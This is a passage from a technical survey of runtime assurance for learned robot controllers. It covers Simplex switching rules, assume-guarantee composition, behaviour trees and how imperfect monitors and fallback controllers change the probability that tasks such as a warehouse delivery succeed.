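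Van Wijk and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulation of a racing drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone had to fly through two gates using seven beacons, which its camera could see only within 4 metres and a 30-degree field of view. They set *T* to 6 seconds and *T*ᵦ to 2.2, so the filtered policy could fly for up to 3.8 seconds without seeing a beacon. The backup took over twice. Near the first gate it climbed and steadied the drone to see one beacon, and near the second it descended to see another. The drone passed both gates and never went more than 6 seconds without seeing a beacon. This was a single simulated flight with the same model that the filter used, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in wind or with an inaccurate model.

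For the carrying subtask, the dock would be the set, with *T* at 120 seconds and *T*ᵦ at 90. The filter would stop the policy from entering any state from which the backup needs more than 90 seconds to reach the dock, even at the start, when almost 120 remain. The rule with a state-dependent time would allow those states early on. Van Wijk and colleagues propose combining several return times, which would make the filter somewhat less restrictive. The method fits driving much better than picking, because no exact model predicts how a box slips.

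### A recoverable region that grows during operation

A deadline rule is hard to work out by hand when a contract has several clauses. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues claimed in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (2023) to be the first to automatically construct Simplex systems for bounded liveness. The rover's decision module already enforced a time limit in 2017, so the new part is deriving the switching rule from a written requirement.

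Their method combines the machine, the backup and the monitors for all clauses in one model. Each monitor's clock is part of the state, so the same position can be recoverable at second 5 but not at second 29. Before deployment, an algorithm starts from a few states and keeps adding the states that the backup could reach from them until no new ones appear. If none of these states breaks the contract, they form the first recoverable region.

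This region is usually much too small. During operation, when the policy proposes an action that leads outside it, the system tries to extend the region before calling the backup. It computes where the backup would take a small box of states around the predicted state. If every state in the box ends up in the known region, or in states the same calculation has already covered, and no clause fails on the way, the system adds the box to the region and lets the policy continue. Otherwise, the backup acts. The guarantee still holds after each extension because the system only adds states with a proof. If the computer is too slow to finish the proof in time, the backup can take over at once while the proof runs in the background for later use.

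In the first experiment, water flows into one tank, through a pipe into a second and then out. Neither level may exceed 0.8 metres, and if the second tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must be back at 0.3 within 30 time units. Maderbacher and colleagues paired the backup with three deliberately poor controllers and ran each for 500 periods. One never let water in, and the backup refilled the tanks each time, just before the deadline became impossible to meet. Another let in too much, so control switched rapidly between it and the backup when the tanks were nearly full. The third acted at random. With all three, the system needed fewer new proofs over time.

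The second experiment simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within 2 time units of entering them. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. In 15,000 periods with the smallest boxes, the system extended the region 2,945 times and called the backup 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it extended the region only 803 times but called the backup 268 times, because proofs for larger boxes fail more often.

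Sometimes the proof fails because the backup handles the new state badly. The system can then search for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the known region, and add it to the backup after verifying it. Repair is slow. Ten simulated laps with it took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

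The water tank experiment is closer to a subtask contract than the car experiment, because its backup has to achieve something by a deadline. The car's backup only steers to the middle of the track and stops, which satisfies the rule about kerbs but would not finish a race. The car model also allows instant changes of speed. A carrying backup that must drive for up to 90 seconds would need much longer predictions, whose errors would have more time to grow.

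The stored proofs describe the backup, not the policy, so they remain valid after engineers retrain the policy. The new policy may visit different states and so require additional proofs.

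## Proving that the whole task still meets its specification

A switching rule for one subtask guarantees that it ends in time and in one of its exit states. A delivery consists of three subtasks, and a backup that completes one of them may use time or battery charge that the others need. Designers therefore need an argument that extends the guarantees for each subtask to the whole delivery.

### When a local fallback preserves the proof

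Three conditions are enough, and each can fail by itself.

| Condition | In the picking subtask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the switch satisfies the backup's assumptions | The box lies on the shelf or hangs in the gripper, and 90 seconds are left | The box is already on the floor |
| The backup ends inside the next subtask's entry states | The robot stands still in front of the shelf, holds the box with at least 20 newtons and has folded its arm | The backup has moved the robot back, and the route to the dock is now 21 metres |
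| Enough time and shared resources are left for the remaining subtasks | The carrying backup could still finish before the delivery is due | Two slow backups have used up the time |

Designers can easily overlook the second failure. If they define the backup's target as "box in the gripper, arm folded", a backup that moves the robot back a little still meets that target. But the move can make the route longer than the 20 metres the carrying contract accepts, and the contract's guarantee then no longer applies.

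The proof goes through the subtasks in order. Suppose the robot begins a subtask in one of that subtask's entry states with enough time and charge. Either the policy reaches an exit state, or the decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still reach one. In both cases the robot ends in an entry state of the next subtask, again with enough time and charge, so the same argument applies. After the last subtask, the box is at the dock. The backup may end in different states from the policy, as long as the next subtask accepts both.

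This argument assumes the backup always succeeds from its recoverable region. If the backup can fail there, the designers have to recalculate the probability that the whole task meets its specification.

### Replacing a component before a run and during it

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) proves a related result for teams of robots with different abilities. Its contract sets a time limit and a required success probability for every event in the task, such as pressing a button, and specifies which event the team attempts next. A component assigns robots to the events and gives them policies. It satisfies the contract if, from the worst entry state, it achieves each event within the time limit with at least the required probability, then moves on to the specified next event.

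If two components each satisfy their own contract, then together they satisfy the combined contract, provided they don't cover the same event and their assignments are compatible. In one test, for example, a king, a rook and a knight press plates to open the gates of a maze, and the knight can't hold down two plates at once. The proof is short because every requirement concerns a single event, and combining the components doesn't change how each event is carried out.

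A team can therefore replace one component with another that satisfies the same contract, without proving the whole task again. Klukas and Neary rely on this during training. When the king kept failing to reach two of the plates, their algorithm gave those plates to the knight.

A backup that takes over during a run must do more than meet the contract, because the contract measures success only from the entry states and with the full time limit. A picking backup may meet the contract when it starts in front of the shelf with an empty gripper and 120 seconds left, but that doesn't show whether it can succeed at second 29 with the box hanging by one corner. It must work from a larger set of starting states and within a shorter time limit than the contract requires, and it must be able to take over the motors from a policy that is still sending commands.

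One solution is to treat the policy, the decision module and the backup as one component. If the switching rule is sound, this component reaches an exit state within 120 seconds from every entry state. It therefore satisfies the original contract, and designers can replace the policy with it before the run starts. What happens during the run is then internal to the component, and the Simplex argument covers it. Klukas and Neary's policies choose actions from the current state alone, but the component's actions also depend on a clock and on which controller is in charge, so designers have to include both in the state.

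Retraining the policy does not invalidate the proof. Wan and colleagues see this as the main attraction of such architectures, since new versions of learned components appear faster than anyone can recertify the whole system. A new backup, however, requires computing its recoverable region again.

The result covers only events that happen one at a time, and it assumes that idle robots don't interfere with the active ones. Each success probability in the experiments is an estimate from 128 trial runs, not a proven lower bound.

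### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Many robots run several components at the same time, such as one that chooses the destination and one that steers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* considers putting one Simplex system around all of them, but the proof then has to cover the whole machine at once. A separate Simplex system around each component is easier to verify but ignores how the components affect each other. A central decision module that picks the best combination of controllers would have to analyse 2ⁿ combinations for *n* components, or 1,024 for ten.

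They use assume-guarantee reasoning instead. The notation ⟨*p*⟩ *M* ⟨*q*⟩ means that if *p* holds at the start of an update period, component *M* ensures that *q* holds until the period ends. The rule is:

if ⟨*p*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*q*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*p*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ and *M*₂ together ⟨*q*⟩.

"True" as an assumption means that the component needs nothing from the others. *M*₁ guarantees *q* as long as *p* holds, and *M*₂ guarantees *p* unconditionally, so together they guarantee *q*. Applying this in every period shows that *q* always holds.

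In the warehouse, *q* could be "the box can still reach the dock on time". The proof that the decision module ensures *q* assumes *p*, that the carrying backup never needs more than 90 seconds. Whoever builds the backup has to prove *p*, and neither proof depends on how the other component works internally.

The dependence runs in one direction only, which avoids circular reasoning. If the driving software is safe as long as the traffic controller keeps the aisle clear, and the traffic controller keeps it clear as long as the robot drives safely, both guarantees could fail together without either component breaking its contract. Rules for mutual assumptions exist, but they need a starting point, which they can get, for example, by letting each component rely only on what the other did in the previous period.

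The rule also treats *p* as either true or false, but a robot knows its state only through sensors that are probably right. Zheng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how uncertainty in one component carries over to the next.

### The rover's battery

The paper's main example is the ground rover whose contract requires enough charge for the trip back to the last power station. The rover has no map. Power stations are scattered around, and it remembers the last one it passed that it could reach directly. A mission planner chooses the next destination every 0.2 seconds, a navigation component steers, and a third component runs the motors.

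The planner's backup sends the rover back to the last station. This is safe only if the return trip uses a known amount of energy. A straight route to the station could run into an unknown obstacle and require a long detour, so navigation has its own backup, which follows the recorded path in reverse. This takes the same wheel speeds as the trip out and therefore about the same energy. It also can't cause a collision if the obstacles never move.

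Let *B* be the battery level and *E* the energy used since the last station. The planner has to switch while the battery can still cover four things:

- driving on for one more period, which costs at most 2.032 units
- turning around, 1.524 units
- retracing that extra period, at most 2.032 units
- retracing everything before it, at most (1 + ε)*E*, where ε allows for errors in steering and position.

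In the simulation ε is 0, and the fixed terms add up to 5.588. The rover therefore turns back when

*B* ≤ *E* + 5.588.

Suppose the battery is above this threshold and the rover drives on. One period later, the battery has fallen by at most 2.032 units, and the energy needed to retrace its path has risen by at most 2.032. The battery still holds more than 1.524 units beyond that need, which is enough to turn around. During the return, each unit spent reduces the energy still needed by one unit, so the rover can't run out before it arrives. If it passes another station on the way out, *E* resets to zero.

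The designers derived the threshold without examining the navigation software's internals. They assumed only that the way back requires at most (1 + ε)*E*, then proved that the backtracking controller meets this bound. The assume-guarantee rule combines the two proofs.

They report a simulation in which the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07. They took this as a sign that the threshold is tight, but the figures barely fit the formula. The return used 29.00 units, including 1.524 for the turn, so the way out must have used 27.476. That puts the threshold at 33.064, which is 3.994 units more than the rover had when it turned back.

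Some delay is normal, because the planner checks only every 0.2 seconds. During one period the battery falls and the threshold rises by the same amount, so the battery can end up below the threshold by at most twice the energy used, or 4.064 in the worst case. For a gap of 3.994, the rover must have used over 98 per cent of the worst-case energy in that period. Driving straight at top speed uses only about 73 per cent by the designers' power formula, and would have left the rover with more than 1.1 units on arrival. The rover may have been turning as fast as it could, or the simulation may have differed slightly from the printed rule. In either case the guarantee held. The rule allows any arrival level up to 4.064, so 0.07 is an extreme result.

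The assumption that ε is 0 matters more in practice. If wheel slip had raised consumption on the way back by five per cent, the same trip would have needed another 1.4 units, and this rover would have stopped just short of the station.

### Switching together

When the planner switches to its backup, navigation must switch to its own at the same moment, which the paper calls coordinated switching. Navigation's contract requires that the way back use at most (1 + ε)*E* if the planner is in recharge mode. While the planner pursues targets, this condition doesn't apply, so navigation meets the requirement automatically. Once the planner switches, only the backtracking controller can meet it. The designers therefore connected the planner's decision signal directly to navigation's switch.

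The contract has a small gap in its wording: it guarantees a low-energy return only in recharge mode, but the planner uses that energy figure earlier, when deciding whether to drive on. The proof works if the guarantee covers the energy the backtracking controller would need to return from the current position, whichever mode the rover is in. A backup's guarantee must hold before the backup is called, because the decision module relies on it to decide whether to call the backup.

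The same problem would arise in the warehouse if the carrying backup could guarantee 90 seconds only when it has the aisle to itself. Other robots may use the aisle while the policy is driving, but the traffic controller has to close it as soon as the backup takes over. The rover's proof assumes that one component can read another's signal instantly, but sending a wireless message and clearing an aisle take time. If they take two seconds, the switch has to happen by second 27 instead of second 29.

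### The rover's deadline

The rover's designers also apply assume-guarantee reasoning to its time limit for visiting all the targets. This version of the rover has a map, and the obstacles stand still. The navigation backup uses the map to plan a path and follows it by turning on the spot and driving straight at constant speed, which puts an upper limit on the travel time between any two points. The planner's backup sends the rover from one target to the next, without the detours that the unverified planner may add.

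The planner's contract assumes that travel times stay within navigation's limits and guarantees that the time needed for the remaining targets is less than the time left. At every step, the decision module finds all positions the rover could reach in one period and computes the longest time the backup could need from any of them. The paper then prints this as the switching condition:

longest time needed < time left − one period.

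This inequality is the condition for continuing with the unverified planner, because when it holds, the backup could still finish after another period. The system must switch to the backup when the inequality fails. Implementing the printed version literally would call the backup when there was plenty of time and keep the unverified planner running when time was running out. The surrounding text describes the correct rule, so this is probably a wording error.

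The proof has the same structure as the one for the battery. The planner meets the deadline if the travel times hold, navigation guarantees the travel times when its backup is active, and the assume-guarantee rule combines the two. The paper only outlines this proof and reports no experiment.

The two guarantees also don't ensure that the rover meets both requirements on the same mission. The designers assume that the battery lasts for the whole mission when they prove the deadline guarantee, and they ignore time when they prove the battery guarantee. A rover that goes back to recharge therefore keeps its battery guarantee but may miss its deadline. A combined proof would have to include the return trip, the charging and the second trip out in the worst-case mission time.

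### Why SOTER guarantees only joint safety

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, combines Simplex systems in a simpler way. Each module is a Simplex system with a decision module that runs every Δ seconds and a backup called the safe controller. Both controllers must run at least once in every Δ and control the same outputs. The safe controller must keep the machine in its safe set forever. There must also be a smaller "safer" set, from which no controller could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ. These conditions ensure that the machine never leaves the safe set. The decision module checks 2Δ ahead because the safe controller may need up to one more period before it acts.

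Modules can be combined if no two of them control the same output. The composition theorem then guarantees that all their safety conditions hold together. The proof is simple because each module's condition has already been proved for any behavior of the rest of the system. Adding another module only restricts that behavior, so the condition still holds in every run that remains possible.

For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a task gets done. If a module must cope with any behaviour of its surroundings, it can't be guaranteed to reach its goal, because the surroundings might block it forever. Finishing a task requires other components to do something useful, and SOTER's modules don't give each other that guarantee. A warehouse robot can meet all three conditions by staying parked all day, where it never hits a rack, runs out of power or puts its arm in the aisle.

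When the battery runs low on Desai and colleagues' drone, the safe controller lands it. This satisfies the safety condition, but the drone abandons its surveillance mission. The battery module only produces a landing plan, and another module has to fly it. If that module could do anything, the drone might hover until its battery was empty. The safety proof therefore seems to need an assumption that the theorem leaves out, of the kind the rover's contracts state explicitly. Desai and colleagues leave coordinated switching between modules to future work.

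Desai and colleagues also tested the drone in 104 hours of simulated flight, over about 1,500 kilometres. The safe controllers prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the safe controller in time. The software ran on an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee when a program runs, so one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

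The rule that modules must not share outputs becomes a problem when several backups need to control the same wheels. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, simulated two delivery robots, each with three monitors. If the battery was low, the backup drove to the charging station. If the planned path left the permitted area, the backup skipped that destination. If both robots were heading for the same place, one of them waited. A single decision module had to choose among these responses, so the designers ranked them by hand, with collisions first, then the permitted area, then the battery.

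Skipping a destination is safe but leaves part of the task undone. The ranking can also weaken a guarantee. If a robot with a low battery has to wait for the other robot, its battery backup doesn't start when its monitor triggers it. The battery guarantee then holds only if the designers know how long the wait can last and reserve enough charge for it. Shivakumar and colleagues say that combining the monitors' decisions is still a manual step.

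When backups are nested, their ranking becomes part of the proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a car with two backups, one that reaches a goal safely and one that only avoids collisions. The two form a Simplex system, which serves as the backup for the unverified controller. Each switch happens slightly before the next controller's assumptions would fail. The car still reaches its goal as long as the goal-reaching backup's assumptions hold. If they fail, the other backup takes over and guarantees only that the car avoids collisions. The switching conditions depend on what the unverified controller can do in one step, and the model assumes that it moves the car sideways by at most half a lane at a time.

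### Behaviour trees with a learned subtree

A behaviour tree organises a robot's actions by priority. Many times a second, it checks a list of conditions in a fixed order and runs the action that belongs to the first one that needs attention. Game developers invented the method, and robotics has adopted it. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, use such a tree to keep a guarantee of arrival after adding a learned controller:

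1. If the machine is too close to a forbidden region, an emergency controller moves it away.
2. Otherwise, if the time limit for the learned controller has passed, a model-based backup takes over.
3. Otherwise, the learned controller acts.

Their first theorem states that the machine stays out of the forbidden region and reaches its goal within a bounded time, whatever the learned controller does. The assumptions are all about the other parts:

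- The emergency controller always succeeds within a bounded time, and no other controller can move so far in one step that it jumps past the zone where the emergency controller starts.
- The backup reaches the goal within a bounded time from every state in a known region, and doesn't leave that region on the way.
- The backup and the learned controller have the same goal.
- The states in which the emergency controller stays inactive are exactly those from which the backup works, plus the goal itself.

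By the last assumption, the backup can start from wherever the learned controller is when its time runs out, or from wherever the emergency controller brings the machine. The backup stays in its region, so the emergency controller does not interrupt it. The total time is at most the time limit plus the longest times the emergency controller and the backup can take.

An exact match between two regions is hard to achieve, so the second theorem gives the emergency controller two boundaries. The controller takes over when the machine crosses the outer boundary and hands back control only inside the inner one. The edge of the backup's region must lie between them. The theorem also adds a condition for states inside the outer boundary from which the backup doesn't work. From these states, the machine must cross the outer boundary within a finite time, so that the emergency controller can bring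 it back to a state the backup can handle. Without this condition, the machine could get stuck between the two boundaries.

The warehouse robot would violate that condition. The emergency controller stays inactive because a box on the floor endangers nobody. The picking backup can't lift the box, so the robot stands in front of it without ever crossing a boundary. The theorem requires the emergency controller to treat unrecoverable states as dangerous even if nobody could get hurt.

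Sprague and Ögren tested the tree on a simulated cart that had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They trained a neural network on 354,918 examples of optimal control. The backup was a controller proven to bring the pole upright from any position. The table shows each controller's time and impulse (the total push it used).

| Controller | Time | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10.249 s | 3.696 N·s |
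| Neural network | 10.253 s | 3.734 N·s |
| Model-based backup | 20.161 s | 8.402 N·s |
| Behaviour tree with both | 14.785 s | 4.479 N·s |

The tree used 20 per cent more impulse than the network alone and 47 per cent less than the backup alone. Most of the increase over the network may have been avoidable. In the run that shows the switch, the time limit is 10 seconds, and the network needs 10.253. If the table describes the same setting, the tree interrupted the network about a quarter of a second before it would have succeeded, which made the run 4.5 seconds longer. In that case, a limit of 11 seconds would have let the network finish and added one second to the guaranteed time.

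Another demonstration doesn't quite match the proof. The proof limits how far the backup can move the cart from the centre to π²(π + *ū*), where *ū* is the strongest push the controller can give, and requires the emergency boundary to be at least that far out. That distance is more than 31 units for any *ū*, but in the plotted run the emergency controller takes over at 4 units. The cart stays close to the centre in that run, but with the boundary at 4 units, nothing rules out the emergency controller interrupting the backup and keeping it from finishing. Everything was simulated without noise, and the experiment shows only the swing-up task.

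A delivery needs several learned controllers in a row. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) builds on a theorem that limits how long such a task can take. Each controller has an operating region, the states in which the tree runs it. The controller must leave this region within a fixed time *h* while staying inside a larger set in which the results of earlier subtasks still hold. For example, a robot that carries an object to its goal must not drop it on the way. If the controllers can be numbered so that the robot only ever moves on to a higher-numbered region, it passes through each region at most once, so a task with *n* controllers takes at most *n* times *h*.

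Backups have to meet both conditions too. A backup that finishes the pick meets them, but a carrying backup that puts the box back on the shelf doesn't, because the robot then returns to the picking subtask and could repeat the two subtasks indefinitely. The proof then needs a limit on the number of attempts, which is part of deciding when the policy may regain control.

### Three sound fallbacks and a late delivery

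Suppose every subtask in the warehouse has a 120-second deadline and a sound fallback that meets it, and the lorry at the dock leaves after 300 seconds. A subtask takes 20 seconds if its policy succeeds, but can take the full 120 if the policy fails late and the fallback has to run.

| Subtasks that need a late backup | Longest delivery time | On time for the lorry? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | Yes |
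| One | 160 seconds | Yes |
| Two | 260 seconds | Yes |
| Three | 360 seconds | No |

In the last row, every decision module switches in time, every backup meets its guarantee, and every subtask ends in an entry state of the next. The box still arrives a minute late because no component tracks the total delivery time.

One remedy is to allot each subtask 100 of the 300 seconds in advance. The backup needs 90 seconds and the handover takes one, so the policy would have to finish within 9. It usually needs 20, so the backup would have to finish nearly every subtask.

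A shared clock works better. The decision module lets the policy continue only if the current backup and all later backups could still finish one after another. With *t* now counted from the start of the delivery, the latest moment for a switch is

*t* = *D* − (sum of the remaining backup times) − (one period for each remaining handover).

While the robot drives to the shelf, this gives a limit of 300 − 270 − 3 = 27 seconds. If the driving policy finishes in 20 seconds, its backup is no longer needed, and the limit for picking rises to 300 − 180 − 2 = 118 seconds on the delivery clock. The picking policy then has 118 − 20 = 98 seconds, far more than its local deadline would allow.

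If the driving policy stalls and the switch comes at second 27, however, its backup may finish only at second 118. The picking backup must then start at once and may take until second 209, and the carrying backup until second 300. The box arrives on time, but the late failure has used up all the spare time, so neither of the other two policies can run. An earlier alarm would help only a little. If the driving module switched at second 10, the picking policy would have 17 seconds, still less than it usually needs. And if the lorry left before second 273, the robot couldn't guarantee the delivery even with the backups in control from the start.

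The same calculation applies to the battery. Suppose each backup can use up to 30 per cent of the charge, and each contract requires at least 30 per cent at the start. A robot that sets off with 80 per cent passes the entry test for driving. If the backups for driving and picking each use their full 30 per cent, the robot passes the test for picking with 50 per cent left but fails the test for carrying with 20 per cent. It is then at the shelf, holding the box, and no controller can guarantee to bring it to the dock. Requiring 90 per cent before the task starts, enough for all three backups, would have kept the robot at the charging station.

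## Recalculating the task's probability of success

A shared clock and a battery reserve protect the delivery only if every backup works as its designers promise. But monitors miss some breaches, false alarms interrupt good runs, and some backups have a measured success rate instead of a proof. The bound of 0.857 for the whole delivery assumes no monitors or backups, so designers have to recalculate it.

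### One subtask with a fallback

Without a monitor, a run that starts in an entry state would complete the subtask with probability *p*. If a run would have succeeded, the monitor raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and the backup then finishes the subtask with probability *r*₀. If a run would have failed, there is a probability *d* that the monitor switches to the backup while the robot is still in the recoverable region, and the backup then succeeds with probability *r*. With the monitor, every run therefore falls into one of four cases. The values in the table assume *p* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = *r*₀ = 0.98.

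| Without a monitor, the policy would | The monitor | Share of runs | Chance that the subtask succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Stays silent | *p*(1 − *f*) = 0.9025 | 1 |
| Succeed | Raises a false alarm | *pf* = 0.0475 | *r*₀ = 0.98 |
| Fail | Switches in time | (1 − *p*)*d* = 0.045 | *r* = 0.98 |
| Fail | Switches too late or never | (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 0.005 | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives the subtask's success probability with a fallback:

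*q* = *p*(1 − *f*) + *pfr*₀ + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

Here *q* is 0.9025 + 0.0466 + 0.0441, or about 0.993. Three such subtasks in a row succeed with probability 0.980, so about one delivery in fifty fails instead of one in seven. Running only the backups would succeed with probability 0.98³, or 0.941, and take up to 270 seconds. Combining the policy with a backup does better because a run usually fails only if both fail, or if the alarm comes too late.

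Late and missing alarms cause most of the remaining failures, 0.005 out of 0.00685, so halving them would improve *q* about five times as much as halving the false alarms. This ranking depends on the good backup, which rescues nearly every run that a false alarm interrupts.

If the policy and its fallback count as one component, *q* can replace *p* in the planning model of Neary and colleagues. A delivery that must succeed with probability 0.95 still needs each subtask to succeed with probability of about 0.983. But with this monitor and backup, the policy itself needs to succeed only 86.4 per cent of the time, so the fallback can save a lot of training.

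A guarantee requires a bound on each of the five numbers that holds from every entry state. These should be lower bounds for *d*, *r* and *r*₀ and an upper bound for *f*. A lower bound also works for *p* as long as 1 − *f*(1 − *r*₀) is greater than *dr*, meaning that a run is more likely to succeed if the policy would have succeeded alone than if it would have failed. Only a very poor monitor would violate this condition.

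### When a fallback lowers the success rate

If the backup only stops the robot safely, *r* and *r*₀ are both zero. The subtask then succeeds only when the policy would have succeeded and the monitor raises no alarm, which has probability 0.9025. Three subtasks in a row succeed with probability 0.735. The earlier figure of 0.857 for such a backup did not account for false alarms.

The robot may still be much safer with the monitor. Without it, 14.3 per cent of deliveries end in an unhandled breach. With the monitor and a reliable stop, only 1.4 per cent do, though 25.1 per cent end with the robot standing safely in the aisle. This trade is worthwhile if a breach could injure someone, but not if a breach only leaves the box on the shelf.

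To raise the success rate, the fallback has to rescue more runs than it spoils. Subtracting *p* from *q* gives the condition

(1 − *p*)*dr* > *pf*(1 − *r*₀).

The left side is the share of runs that the backup saves from failure, and the right side is the share that would have succeeded but fail because of a false alarm. If the backup succeeds half the time after both true and false alarms, the condition becomes 0.0225 > 0.475*f*, so *f* must be below about 4.7 per cent. The monitor in the example has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it would slightly reduce the task's probability of success.

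If *r* and *r*₀ are equal, the condition is that the backup's odds of success must be better than the ratio of false alarms to timely true ones. Römer and colleagues' detector caught 72 per cent of failures and interrupted 16 per cent of good runs. If the policy succeeded 95 per cent of the time, this detector would produce about four false alarms for each true one, so the backup would have to succeed in at least 81 per cent of cases, even if every alarm came in time.

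A better policy makes the condition harder to meet, because the backup has fewer failures to prevent. With the example's monitor, the backup must succeed about 51 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.95, but 85 per cent if *p* is 0.99. Designers who retrain a policy should therefore check the condition again, since a monitor that used to help may now lower the task's probability of success.

### Why the real figure may be lower

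The backup's success rate in ordinary trials is too high to use for *r*. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains why for systems that run two different programs as separate channels for the same job. If one channel fails on a randomly chosen case, the case is probably a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it than on an average case.

Suppose one box in ten has slippery cardboard, which the entry test doesn't detect. The policy fails on 1 per cent of ordinary boxes and 41 per cent of slippery ones, an average of 5 per cent. The backup fails on 0.2 per cent of ordinary boxes and 18 per cent of slippery ones, an average of 2 per cent. But 82 per cent of the policy's failures involve a slippery box, so the backup succeeds in only 85 per cent of them. If all three subtasks were like this, with false alarms spread evenly over the good runs, the delivery's success probability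 would be 0.964 instead of 0.980. Nearly twice as many deliveries would fail, although each controller's average success rate is unchanged.

The formula is still correct in this case, but *r* must be estimated from trials that start in the states where the monitor raised its alarms. The same applies to *r*₀, because false alarms also tend to occur in unusual scenes. With a proven backup, difficult cases lower *d* instead, because a slippery box leaves the recoverable region sooner.

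A shared cause of failure is worse than a shared difficulty. Suppose a dirty camera lens makes the policy, the monitor and the backup all fail in one subtask in a hundred. These runs are a fifth of the policy's failures, so *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the delivery's success probability falls to 0.954. Even a perfect monitor and backup could not raise it above 0.99³, or 0.970, as long as they use the same camera. Giving the monitor and the backup a laser scanner and wheel sensors would help more than improving either one.

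Designers can multiply the subtasks' probabilities only if each one also holds from the states in which the previous subtask's backup ends. In the example, about 9 per cent of successful subtasks end with the backup in control. If the next contract does not cover the backup's exit states, designers can count only the runs that the policy finishes by itself. Driving and picking then contribute 0.9025 each, and carrying, which has no successor, contributes 0.993. The guaranteed probability of a successful delivery is therefore 0.809, which is lower than the 0.857 they could guarantee with no fallback.

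A less obvious version of this error occurs when the backup's exits lie inside the next subtask's entry set but hardly any test runs started there. If carrying succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time from the policy's exits but only 80 per cent from the backup's, its actual average success rate would be 97.6 per cent.

### Bounds for monitors that make mistakes

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits *f*, and calibration on recorded faults can limit misses in the same way. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the probability that a monitor misses a fault by the sum of three terms: the designers' target miss rate, 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* calibration scores, and the distance between the conditions during calibration and those during use. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions.

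With a target of 5 per cent and 99 recorded faults, the monitor misses at most 6 per cent of faults, as long as conditions stay the same. Collecting 99 faults from a policy that fails once in twenty runs takes about 2,000 runs. If the distance between the old and new conditions is 0.1, the limit rises to 16 per cent. In the example, setting *d* to 0.84 and assuming that every detection comes in time gives the delivery a 0.971 probability of success. The third term is useful mainly as a warning, because designers rarely know how far the new conditions are from the old.

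A bound also has to account for late alarms. Al-Eryani describes a result by Kaczmarek (2026) that treats the monitor as a random sensor and limits the probability of failure within a fixed period. Kaczmarek derives this limit from measurements of how often the monitor misses a failure, how often it raises a false alarm, and how its detection delays are distributed. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

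The example of the slipping box, which falls after 4 seconds, shows why the whole distribution of delays matters. If the monitor eventually detects 96 per cent of slips, and 94 per cent of those alarms come early enough for the backup to take hold of the box, *d* is 0.96 × 0.94, or about 0.9. An average delay of 2 seconds would not be enough to calculate *d*, because every alarm could take 2 seconds, or a quarter could take 6 and come too late.

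Such a bound requires a stable error rate. Al-Eryani objects that errors have no stable rate when an attacker controls some of the measurements. A stuck sensor may be almost as bad. If it causes a miss in every run until someone replaces it, a miss rate averaged over a year is a poor estimate of the rate while the sensor is stuck.

Wan and colleagues bound the error of each test instead of each run. A safety violation can occur only if the monitor allows an unsafe action at some step, or if the proof behind the backup doesn't apply. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities, plus the probability that the proof doesn't apply. The bound holds for any policy, even one that is replaced during the run, and doesn't require the errors to be independent.

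A monitor that tests ten times a second performs 1,200 tests in 120 seconds, so an error probability of 1 in 100,000 per test adds up to 1.2 per cent. Wan and colleagues also give a version that avoids this sum by using error limits for the state estimate that hold over the entire run with a chosen probability. If the monitor calculates its set of safe actions from that estimate without further randomness, it adds no other risk. Both versions concern safety, so neither shows that the box arrives.

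### A risk budget for noisy machines

An ordinary recoverable region requires disturbances with a known limit, which many noise models lack. Under Gaussian noise, for example, arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, though extremely unlikely, so no state is certain to be recoverable. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* replaces the region with a risk budget ρ, the highest acceptable probability that the machine leaves its safe set during a run of fixed length.

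Before deployment, an algorithm divides the states into a fine grid. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the lowest probability of leaving the safe set that any controller could achieve from each grid cell. The controller that achieves it becomes the backup, called the safety advisor. During the run, a supervisor handles each action that the unverified controller proposes in three steps:

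1. It multiplies the probabilities of staying safe in each past step, given the states and actions that occurred. The product starts at 1 and shrinks as the machine takes risks.
2. It calculates the probability of staying safe until the end if the proposed action goes ahead now and the advisor acts from then on.
3. It accepts the action if the product of these two numbers is at least 1 − ρ. Otherwise, the advisor acts for this step.

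In one test, a room had to stay between 19 and 21 degrees for six hours, with a controller that never turned on the heating. Alone, the controller failed in all one million simulated runs. With the supervisor and a budget of 1 per cent, 99.02 per cent of runs stayed within the limits, although the supervisor accepted 19 per cent of the controller's actions. The advisor alone reached 99.18 per cent. In a traffic-light simulation with a budget of 0.05 per cent, the violation rate was 0.042 per cent and the acceptance rate 8.5 per cent. Each decision took about 33 microseconds.

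The simulations stay within the budget, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that the inequality in the last step holds along every path, but the supervisor enforces it only for the unverified controller's actions. After unlucky outcomes, even the advisor's action may violate it.

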